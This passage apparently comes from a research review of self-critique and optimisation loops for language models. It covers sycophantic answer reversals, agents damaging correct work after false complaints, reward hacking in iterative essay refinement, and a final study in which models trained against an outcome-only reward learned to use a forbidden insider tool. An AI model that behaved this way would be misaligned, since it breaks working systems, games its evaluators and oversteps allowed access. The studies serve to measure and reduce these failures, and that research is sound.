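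One explanation is that the generator changes its answer on some questions but not others. Suppose it starts with every answer right, then keeps its answer on two thirds of the questions and always switches between the right answer and one plausible wrong answer on the other third. Accuracy then alternates between 100% and 67% indefinitely. This can happen with a critic that always objects and a generator that sees only its latest answer, with no memory of earlier rounds.

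The averages *c* and *w* don't show this split. In the worked example, *w* comes from the 3.5% of questions that GPT-4o got wrong at the start, which are presumably its hardest. After round one, most of the wrong answers are to questions it originally got right, which should be easier for it to correct.

Memory could also contribute. A generator that can see its first two answers and an objection to each may return to the first because it has run out of plausible alternatives. Ming and colleagues' evaluators had no memory, so they criticised the returning answer as if it were new. An evaluator with access to the history might detect that it had objected to both answers.

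However, seeing an earlier answer can make a model more likely to keep it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* tested this by giving a model advice about its answer.

This 2025 study found that models changed their answers 17.2% of the time when they could see their original answer and 33.2% of the time when they could not. Rerunning the four rounds with the history hidden from the generator would show how much of the zigzag depends on that history. Either way, when a generator swings like this, its final score depends partly on the round limit, since stopping one round earlier or later can change the score a lot.

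### Training an evaluator to do less damage

Xie and colleagues used the two-state model to motivate a training method called CTRL, which aims to raise *w* without lowering *c*. CTRL trains only the evaluator, which learns from critiques written by a model that could see test results, then trains by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the evaluator writes several critiques of a program, the generator revises the program in response to each, and a critique earns a reward of 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the evaluator sees no test results, and the loop stops once it judges the program correct.

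The generator in the table is Qwen2.5-Coder, the same model that Xie and colleagues trained as the evaluator. The figures are the percentages of problems solved on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, and MBPP+, a set of basic ones. Without critiques, the generator solved 7.88% of the CodeContests problems and 77.83% of the MBPP+ problems.

| Evaluator | CodeContests, 1 round | CodeContests, 5 rounds | MBPP+, 1 round | MBPP+, 5 rounds |
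|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 9.21 | 77.83 | 76.03 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 12.48 | 77.46 | 74.60 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 16.24 | 78.84 | 78.68 |

GPT-4o's critiques raised accuracy on the hard problems and lowered it on the easy ones. We would expect this if accuracy started below the settling point on the hard problems and above it on the easy ones. CTRL roughly doubled the score on the hard problems and did not lower it on the easy ones.

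Much of the improvement came from breaking fewer working programs. After the first stage of training, one round of critique led to a repaired program on 3.52% of all CodeContests problems but a broken one on 3.03%, so the net result was no better than with the untrained evaluator. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 4.73% and 0.85%.

These are shares of all problems, so they must be converted before they go into the equation. Breaking 0.85% out of the 7.88% of solutions that worked gives *c* ≈ 0.89, and repairing 4.73% out of the 92.12% that didn't gives *w* ≈ 0.05. With these values, the model predicts 22% after five rounds, well above the 16.24% that Xie and colleagues measured, probably because the first rounds fix the easier problems and *w* falls for those that remain. For the untrained evaluator, the model's prediction of 9.3% is almost exactly right.

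CTRL also helped a stronger generator, GPT-4o, whose CodeContests score rose from 20.61% to 25.45% after five rounds with the Qwen-based evaluator, although its MBPP+ score hardly changed.

### Do newer models still give in?

The models that Ming and colleagues tested date from April 2025 or earlier. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked three newer models and Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer, right or wrong, with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The table converts their counts into percentages.

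| Model | Right answers lost: "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost: "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed: "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed: "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 71% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 23% | 9% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 19% | 9% | 14% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly stood by its answers when questioned and abandoned most of them when contradicted. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, giving up more than twice as many right answers to a mild question as to a flat denial. A model's reaction to one kind of objection is thus a poor guide to its reaction to another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same on a much larger scale, with about 760,000 tests of eleven leading models. Objections that asserted the opposite verdict and objections that only expressed doubt ranked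 the models in almost unrelated orders. ("Sycophancy" is the tendency to agree with someone at the expense of accuracy.)

Huang and Zhang also found that models change their answers several times more readily when they are close to undecided. But about half of the most affected cases were questions on which the model was certain, so an optimisation loop can't rely on the generator's confidence to protect its right answers.

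Among small models, size seems to affect the balance between right answers lost and wrong answers corrected. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that one Qwen and one Llama model abandoned 42–43% of their right answers under pressure and corrected only 12.5–14% of their wrong ones. A follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found that the two rates become equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Equal rates still harm a generator that is usually right, because its accuracy falls over repeated rounds until it settles at 50%.

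### From answers to finished work

When a question has one short answer, a wrong critique can overturn a right answer unusually easily. Agents that write code or reports can check a critique by running tests or looking things up, but two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that this helps them recognise false critiques less than one would hope.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models, from the small 3.5 Flash-Lite to the much stronger 4.0 Argon. In one experiment, each model judged whether a patch met each of its requirements, then received a complaint that named no failing case. Across the five models, the complaint reversed the verdict on 12.2% of the requirements that the patch did meet. It lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong, so they were treating it as general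 bad news rather than as a claim to check.

Stronger models were generally better at keeping right answers when a critique was wrong. On very hard academic questions, mistaken criticism overturned 70.2% of Flash-Lite's right answers and 7.5% of Argon's. But Argon still reversed 9–10% of its correct verdicts on patches. When writing code themselves, the models edited files after 56–80% of mistaken complaints. Most of those edits were harmless. For example, 3.8 Flash made unnecessary edits after 80% of the complaints but broke working requirements after only 5%.

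*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the false complaint harder to check. In each of the 365 tasks in its benchmark, CAVE-BENCH, an agent has correct work, either its own or inherited, and is then told that the work caused a later problem. The files contain good reasons for leaving the work alone, but the deciding fact is on a system the agent can't reach. The right response is to change nothing and ask for evidence. To measure the damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of events, such as connections to a website, and counted how many failed.

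Across fourteen recent models, the share of runs in which the model damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

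Weaker models tended to accept the blame and act on it. In more than half of the runs where Opus 5 did damage, it had first cited the evidence in favour of the work, so an evaluator or a person who read only its reasoning could conclude that it had understood the situation.

Having just checked the work did not protect agents from wrong critiques either. When they had completed and verified it in the same session, they defended it with evidence about 7 percentage points less often than when they had inherited it with saved records.

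The accusations in CAVE-BENCH come from colleagues, project files and the agent's own notes, and Bui's complaints come from simulated users. Neither study used an LLM evaluator with a plausible technical critique, so the rates may not carry over exactly. Some direct evidence for code comes from two 2026 studies cited in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), in which self-refinement without test results, or a reviewing agent's edits, broke programs that had been passing their tests.

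### Making generators harder to mislead

Bui tested increasingly insistent prompts telling the generator to stand firm, using 476 questions per model. Half the questions came with a hint that wrongly challenged a right answer, and half with a hint that pointed out a real mistake. The models resisted more of the bad hints, but they also rejected more of the good ones. In the two-state model, such a prompt raises *c* and lowers *w*.

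Before the agent reads the feedback, Bui's own method has it write down its main claims, its confidence in each, and any checks it has made. The agent then compares each complaint with this record. If the agent was confident and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, it runs a check. It edits immediately only when it was already unsure and the complaint identifies the problem.

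With the record, the share of correct patch verdicts that the models reversed fell from 12.2% to 0.02%. On professional reports, mistaken complaints led the models to spoil 12.0% of good drafts with the record and 54.7% without it. The models still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts with the record, compared with 24 without it. When the agent wrote the record after reading the complaint instead of before, it still spoiled 45.3% of the good drafts, apparently because the complaint had already influenced its assessment.

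The method needs an extra model call each turn, and an agent that writes its record too early can commit itself to an unfinished draft. The method also depends on the agent having good grounds for its confidence. On financial questions, the smaller models often started with a wrong calculation, and keeping it lowered their accuracy.

Mao and colleagues tested a stricter rule that required the agent to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The rule cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The share fell to 10.8% with software that blocked destructive actions when the agent seemed to be giving in without evidence. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that rejected all criticism would have scored perfectly. These results therefore don't show how many real faults the rule would leave in place.

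Training can also change how readily a model defers to critiques, sometimes for the worse. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that predict chemical reactions, models that were told their answers were wrong abandoned 22–32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. The effect was worst after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that a judge prefers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that training on examples of critiques and revisions may teach a model to follow critiques whether or not they are correct.

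Training models to resist sycophancy involves the same trade-off as the stubborn prompts. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that discouraging a model from abandoning right answers when it has received no new information can make it worse at correcting wrong answers when it has received evidence. One way to guard against this is to train on both situations. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) assembled 5,000 training examples for models that process audio, with 3,750 targeting misleading feedback and 1,250 targeting the model's response to corrections.

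## When does wrong feedback leave optimisation unharmed?

A loop that rewrites a prompt or retrains a model uses dozens or thousands of critiques, so a single bad one matters less than when a generator revises one answer. In one experiment, a prompt optimiser showed no significant loss of accuracy when given false answer keys. Wrong feedback can be harmless because the optimiser doesn't depend on it being right, or because the errors affect good and bad candidates equally and cancel out.

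### Optimising prompts with false answer keys

Melcer and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model answered training questions, identified what was wrong with its answers and rewrote its own prompt. Each run had ten rounds of three questions.

The experiments used three tasks. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions. In Web of Lies, characters accuse each other of lying, and the model has to say whether three of them are telling the truth, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Multistep Arithmetic uses invented mathematical operations.

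The feedback normally showed Claude the correct answer to each question. In the false-key condition, the researchers replaced this answer with the next option in the list (GPQA), a random answer (Web of Lies) or the correct number plus a random whole number from −10 to 10 (Multistep Arithmetic). Each question kept the same false answer throughout, so repeating a question would not have exposed the error. A third condition left the answer out.

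The researchers ran each setting 30 times without validation and 5 times with it. In the validated runs, the optimiser wrote three candidate prompts per round and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt on 50 other questions.

False answers in training did not significantly reduce performance on any task, with or without validation. The smallest p-value in the twelve comparisons was 0.20, which means that if false answers did no harm, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about one time in five.

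Leaving the answers out did hurt performance on Web of Lies in the runs without validation, so a false answer was apparently better than none on that task. This may be because most random answers include a definite "yes" or "no", which would still show Claude that it was saying "unknown" too often.

False answers in the validation set hurt optimisation on Multistep Arithmetic, but only for one of the two rewriting methods tested. The result barely reached significance (p = 0.024, threshold 0.025) and could be due to chance, since there were six such comparisons across the three tasks. There is still good reason to expect harm, because an answer passes validation only if it matches the key, and hardly any answer would match a key that is off by a random amount. Nearly every prompt would score close to zero, so the optimiser would have little basis for keeping an improved prompt.

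The validated runs are too few to show that false training answers are harmless. If false answers had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), comparing five runs with five others would detect it only 12% of the time. In the settings with 30 runs, the chance of detecting it is 79%, but smaller effects could still go unnoticed.

Melcer and colleagues think the gains came mostly from the answer format and from general instructions, such as reasoning step by step or keeping within the length limit. The optimiser can learn these even from questions with false answer keys. In support of this, asking Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any questions raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond and Multistep Arithmetic. After 100 rounds with false keys, Claude had still not learned the false answers from the prompts.

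In one run, a wrong critique even helped. An LLM evaluator with no answer key said that three characters in a Web of Lies puzzle were all telling the truth, when one character's status could not be determined. The optimiser turned this into an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles always have definite answers. Some of the puzzles have no definite answer, but Claude's "unknown" was usually wrong, so the instruction raised accuracy. Correct feedback tended to produce milder advice, which Claude often followed only halfway before giving up. The same instruction would presumably do harm on puzzles where "unknown" was often right.

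### True feedback that makes the prompt worse

Accurate feedback can also damage a prompt, as in the earlier example from Xu and colleagues. To prevent this, their method, STEVE, modifies TextGrad to draw critiques only from questions that the current prompt gets wrong, and adds the acceptance gate described earlier.

They tested the changes separately on school mathematics (GSM8K), yes/no questions that need common sense (StrategyQA) and counting objects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

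| Version | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Critiques of right answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Critiques of all answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| STEVE without the gate | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| STEVE | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Critiques of correct answers were roughly useless on average, presumably because an evaluator that has to suggest improvements to a correct answer will suggest unnecessary ones. Critiques of wrong answers helped, but they could also lead to excessive changes. In one run without the gate, accuracy rose to 88.9% and then fell to 73.2% by the twelfth step, as the optimiser kept adding rules for difficult cases until the prompt was more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long.

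Xu and colleagues compared methods on ten benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 as the generator and three models to write the critiques and prompts. TextGrad finished with a lower score than the starting prompt in 5 of the 30 combinations of benchmark and model, while STEVE never did. STEVE improved on the starting prompt by more than 15 points on average.

STEVE's advantage over TextGrad is less consistent with newer models. When GPT-5.4 optimised prompts for GPT-5.4-mini, STEVE scored 52% on a hard counting task, compared with 44% for TextGrad, and 44% on a geometry task, compared with 34%. On mathematics and data-science code, the two methods were within half a point of each other.

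Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since most of the original test sets had 100 questions or fewer. For example, accuracy on object counting was 92.0% when the gate's sample had 5 questions, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40, though there is no obvious reason why a larger sample should make the gate worse.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Melcer and colleagues', because the two experiments changed different things. A false answer key can still lead to sensible general advice, whereas critiquing a right answer means requesting an unnecessary change. The generators also differed. GPT-3.5 is much weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may be easier to confuse with a long prompt.

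### When an evaluator's errors cancel out

Many optimisers also use an evaluator to choose between prompts, and here one can work out exactly when errors matter. Let *q* be a prompt's true pass rate, the share of tasks on which its output is right. Let *m* be the evaluator's wrong-rejection rate and *f* its wrong-acceptance rate. The evaluator passes a share 1 − *m* of the right outputs and a share *f* of the wrong ones, so

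observed pass rate = *q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*f* = *f* + *q*(1 − *m* − *f*)

If *m* and *f* are the same for every prompt, the observed rate is a straight-line function of the true one. The gap between two prompts shrinks to 1 − *m* − *f* times its true size, but the better prompt still scores higher as long as *m* + *f* is below 1. At exactly 1, every prompt gets the same expected score, and above 1 the order reverses.

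Suppose two prompts have true pass rates of 0.6 and 0.7, and the evaluator has *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.3. Their observed rates are

0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

The better prompt still scores higher, but by 5 points instead of 10. The amount of data needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the data needed. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level requires about 350 tasks per prompt with a perfect evaluator and about 1,470 with this one. With 50 tasks per prompt, the better prompt would score higher about 85% of the time with the perfect evaluator and 70% with the faulty one.

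These error rates are realistic. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort had a factor of 0.49 on the Django patches, and the LLM evaluator in *Checking the Checkers* had a factor of 0.50 on MATH-500. Both made many mistakes, but either could rank prompts correctly given enough tasks, provided its error rates were the same for every prompt.

That condition can easily fail. Suppose *f* rises to 0.6 for the weaker prompt alone, perhaps because that prompt makes the generator sound more confident when it is wrong. Its observed rate becomes

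0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.6) = 0.72

The weaker prompt now scores higher than the better prompt's 0.65. For this to happen, *f* only has to rise from 0.3 to just over 0.425. Collecting more data only makes the optimiser more likely to choose the weaker prompt. An optimiser that tries many prompts may well find one like this, and so exploit the evaluator's errors.

Errors can also differ between types of task. Suppose half the tasks are algebra, where the observed score changes by 0.8 times the change in true accuracy, and half are geometry, where the factor is 0.2. A new prompt gains 10 points on algebra and loses 20 on geometry, so true accuracy falls by 5 points. The observed score rises by 8 points on algebra and falls by 4 on geometry, so overall it rises by 2, even though the evaluator treats both prompts alike on each type of task.

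An evaluator's error rates can also change with the generator. In one study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, a reference-free evaluator accepted 32% of a weak generator's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger one's. Rates measured at the start of a loop may therefore be out of date by the end.

Someone who tampers with the feedback can also make the rates unequal on purpose. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that prompt optimisers are more vulnerable to tampered feedback than to tampered inputs.

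### Random errors in reinforcement learning

The factor 1 − *m* − *f* also appears when the loop changes a model's weights. GRPO, a common training method, takes a group of answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, right answers receive 1 − *m* on average and wrong ones receive *f*. The model learns from the difference between these averages, which is again 1 − *m* − *f*.

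Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this result in *Rate or Fate?* and tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They marked the model's programs with unit tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. The table shows the share of new problems the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of them.

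| Wrong acceptances (*f*) | Wrong rejections (*m*) | 1 − *m* − *f* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training helped whenever the factor was clearly positive, did almost nothing when it was zero, and destroyed the model's ability when it was slightly negative. Wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections at the same value of the factor.

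According to the theory, random errors only slow training, so a factor of 0.5 would mean about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The experiment can't confirm that the noisy runs would have caught up, because they were still behind when it stopped after 1,410 steps. The theory also has an exception: noise lowers the final accuracy too when training uses a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, which is a common safeguard.

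*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports more tolerance of wrong feedback in a larger model, Qwen3 8B, trained on basic Python problems. The researchers randomly chose groups of answers to the same problem and reversed every test result in those groups. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average test score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 achieved with accurate rewards. It was 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower from 40%. These estimates are imprecise, and at a 20% reversal rate the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

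Reversing whole groups is a fairly mild kind of noise. At a rate of 20%, four fifths of the groups push the model in the right direction and one fifth push it equally hard the other way, so on average 60% of the push remains. Flipping individual test results independently also distorts the comparison between answers in the same group. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 89.1 with whole groups reversed, but 85.4 with individual results flipped.

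Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with LLM evaluators that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter evaluator and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0 for real tests. They ran the optimisation only once with each evaluator. The smaller evaluator was less accurate and also made different kinds of errors, so it isn't clear which difference lowered the score.

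Tolerance of noise also depends on the model being trained. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although the factor at that level is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Of the 46 studies in that survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, which may make noise look less harmful than it is. In one of them, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but Qwen's training data may have included the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B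 did so for 3.8%.

### When the wrong answers are the model's own

An evaluator that shares the generator's misconceptions will reward the same wrong answer every time, so random flips are a poor model of its errors. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this kind of systematic error in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the answer key.

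An earlier study reported that training on entirely wrong answers worked almost as well as training on right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked its data and found that at least 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software failed to recognise an equivalent form.

Once they removed those, wrong answers did reduce accuracy. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was. The model earned rewards 149% higher with the false key than with the true one, because it already tended to give the false answers.

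Training on the entirely false answer key still improved the model's first attempts, but no more than rewarding it for putting any final answer in the required box. As in Melcer and colleagues' experiment, the model seems to have learned mostly about format from the wrong feedback. Replacing the key with random numbers, which the model would rarely match, left it worse than before training.

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms with an answer key that was half wrong. None did consistently better than ordinary GRPO, not even one that corrects for noise and was given the true error rate. That correction assumes that errors occur at random, whereas here they depended on the question.

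Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) is more encouraging. It also put the model's most frequent wrong answers in the answer key, but reports that performance stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of the key wrong. Qwen tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but both Qwen and Llama got worse at 50% on graph problems. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, since a loss of a point or two could still count as close to normal.

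A wrong label does more harm if the model sometimes produces the false answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label "inactive" if it only wastes the example and "active" if training reinforces the false answer. If the answer key wrongly lists 17 and the model never answers 17, no attempt earns a reward and the model learns nothing from that question. But if the model answers 17 one time in five, training will make that answer more common.

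Systematic wrong rejections can similarly do less harm than systematic wrong acceptances. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all the correct answers, but the Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic, so the error only delayed training. If a checker rejects every answer to a class of questions, however, the model can't get around the error or learn from those questions. Systematic wrong acceptances were more dangerous because the models could learn to trigger them instead of solving the problems.

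## Why can an evaluator's scores rise while the work gets no better?

When a loop keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs, scores rise faster than quality even if the evaluator's errors are purely random. The chosen output is probably better than average, but the evaluator probably also overrated it.

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 outputs scores about

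1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5

above average. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of this lead. The winner is really only about 1.25 better than average.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for the amount by which the evaluator overrates the winner:

overrating = *m* × √(*V* × (1 − λ))

Here *m* is the expected largest draw (1.77 for 16 outputs), *V* is the variance of the error, and λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. With *V* = 1 and λ = 0.5, the overrating is 1.25. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises *V* to 4 and lowers λ to 0.2. The winner's score would then be almost 4 above average, but its quality would be only 0.8 above average.

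A perfect evaluator would pick an output 1.77 better than average from the 16, or 1.27 better from six. Random error of this kind therefore wastes about ten of the 16 attempts, but the chosen output is still better on average than one picked at random.

### When most changes are harmful

A candidate can be better than average and still be worse than what the loop already has. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, showed that random error can make a system worse when the average candidate is worse than the current version. Suppose every rewrite of a prompt fixes the answers to 4% of questions and breaks the answers to 6%, so it lowers accuracy by 2 points. If the loop tests a rewrite on 16 random questions, the rewrite will fix more answers than it breaks about 24% of the time, and the loop will keep it and record a gain of at least 6 points. With new questions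 each round, the prompt loses about half a point per round on average, even though every change the loop records is an improvement. Testing on 256 questions would cut the share of rewrites it keeps to about 13%.

Hu and Tang tested real loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. They also scored the candidate instructions on 600 questions that the loops never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4–39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. By the end, the loops' own scores exceeded accuracy on the 600 unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the loops tested on 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when they tested on 256.

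Hu and Tang's exploratory runs showed the predicted steady decline in true accuracy, but their larger, preregistered study did not. One possible reason is that real loops usually reuse the same test questions. A prompt that scores well by luck is hard to beat on those questions, so the loop may stop accepting changes, good or bad.

### Errors that are easier to raise than quality

Random error explains why scores exaggerate progress, but it doesn't usually explain why quality stalls or falls when the candidates are no worse than the current version. That normally happens only when the evaluator overrates worse outputs.

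The selection calculation shows how strong this tendency has to be. If quality and error are normal but no longer independent, the expected quality gain from picking the top score is

quality gain = *m* × (variance of quality + covariance) / (standard deviation of scores)

The covariance measures how much quality and the evaluator's error rise and fall together, and it is negative when the evaluator tends to overrate worse outputs. Selecting the highest-scoring output lowers quality on average when the covariance is negative and larger in size than the variance of quality. For example, if quality has a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.7 with quality, the covariance is −1.4. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs then scores about 2.6 above average, but its quality is about 0.5 below average.

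A generator that revises its work can also produce outputs that the evaluator overrates, either on purpose or by following advice. Suppose one edit in ten is a real improvement, which adds 1 point to both score and quality. The other nine add impressive wording, which raises the score by 1 and lowers quality by 0.2. After ten edits, the score is up by 10 and quality is down by 0.8. Raising the score without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking. It can happen without the generator having any information about the evaluator's weakness, as long as impressive wording is easier to produce than real improvements.

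A constant error is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*).

Independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection in one case, when extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that very strict selection then leaves quality no better than average. It also proves that if extreme errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, stricter selection keeps raising quality.

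Suppose an evaluator adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points to one output in 100, while real quality varies by only a few points. Among 16 outputs, there is a 15% chance that any has a bonus, so the highest-scoring output is usually a good one. Among 1,000 outputs, several almost certainly have a bonus, and the highest-scoring output is usually the one with the largest bonus, so choosing from more outputs gives a worse result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows a similar pattern when a system picks the highest-scoring of a growing number of outputs. The measured score keeps rising, while true quality first rises and then collapses.

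Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models, which are trained to score outputs, and found them mostly consistent with extreme errors being rare. Extreme errors are also less of a concern for an LLM evaluator that gives marks from 1 to 10, because no single error can exceed 9 points.

### The essay experiment

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that an evaluator's scores can rise while the work gets no better. The experiment began with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One instance of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score and suggested improvements. Another instance of the same model then rewrote the essay. This cycle ran for five rounds with GPT-3.5 and five with GPT-4.

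They then recruited 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities to mark the essays using the same rubric. Three people marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run. The loop kept every revision, so the selection effect described above can't explain the results.

GPT-3.5's marks for the original essays were close to the human ones. Over the rounds its marks rose and then levelled off, while the human marks rose much less and fell in the last round. The human marks kept rising along with the model's only on grammar; on the other criteria they levelled off after one round or fell towards the end. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human marks were rising again by the end.

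In one published run, a student's essay about leading a school speaking team earned higher marks after only small changes. The first rewrite reworded the story without adding any events, and the mark for detail rose from 5 to 8. In response to feedback that the essay needed deeper reflection, the generator then reworded the opening and added two general sentences about leadership at the end. The mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. This time the critique contained only praise, and the generator returned the essay unchanged. The evaluator then lowered the mark for detail from 9 to 7, so some of the change in marks was noise.

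#### Shared history or shared weaknesses?

Pan and colleagues let the generator and the evaluator each see either one or three earlier rounds, and tested all four combinations. When both saw the same number, the evaluator's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant.

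The researchers also had GPT-3.5 mark each version separately, without the history, and these marks stayed close to the human ones. This is the most informative control in the experiment because it removed only the history and kept the model, rubric and essays the same. GPT-3.5's marks reflected the essays' little improvement when it marked each version separately, but not when it marked them inside the loop.

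Pan and colleagues suggest that the generator and evaluator misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model, and that a shared history strengthens this effect. The marks given without the shared history show that shared weaknesses alone were not enough to cause the inflation. The researchers never paired two different models, so it is unclear whether shared weaknesses were necessary. If a different model with the same history inflated its marks just as much, the history would be the main cause.

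It is also unclear why a gap would require the two histories to match. The evaluator could see at least one earlier round in every combination, including those without a significant gap, so seeing that the generator followed its advice does not seem enough to make it raise its marks. With 23 essays per combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap, so the difference between matched and unmatched histories may be smaller than it looks.

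Later work has confirmed the general problem more than this explanation of it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that an evaluator without reference answers tends to score how plausible an answer looks, and that a model trained against it learns to exploit this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt optimiser in a production system that filled its explanations with terms the evaluator favoured, and likens this to the essay results. Neither paper repeats the comparison of histories. Hiding earlier rounds from the evaluator is easy and seems worth trying, but the evidence that it helps comes mainly from one experiment on old models.

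### When the evaluator sees only the result

An evaluator can also correctly judge everything it sees and still reward bad work, when the fault is in something it doesn't see. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models that answered questions by searching the web.

The models also had a tool called Insider Lookup, which returned the official answer. According to its instructions, only internal staff were allowed to use it. During reinforcement learning, the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the official one, not on how the model had found it. The table shows the results in percent.

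| Model | Used the forbidden tool: before training | Used the forbidden tool: after training | Correct without the tool: before training | Correct without the tool: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.2 | 99.7 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9 | 99.9 | 27.6 | 0.0 |
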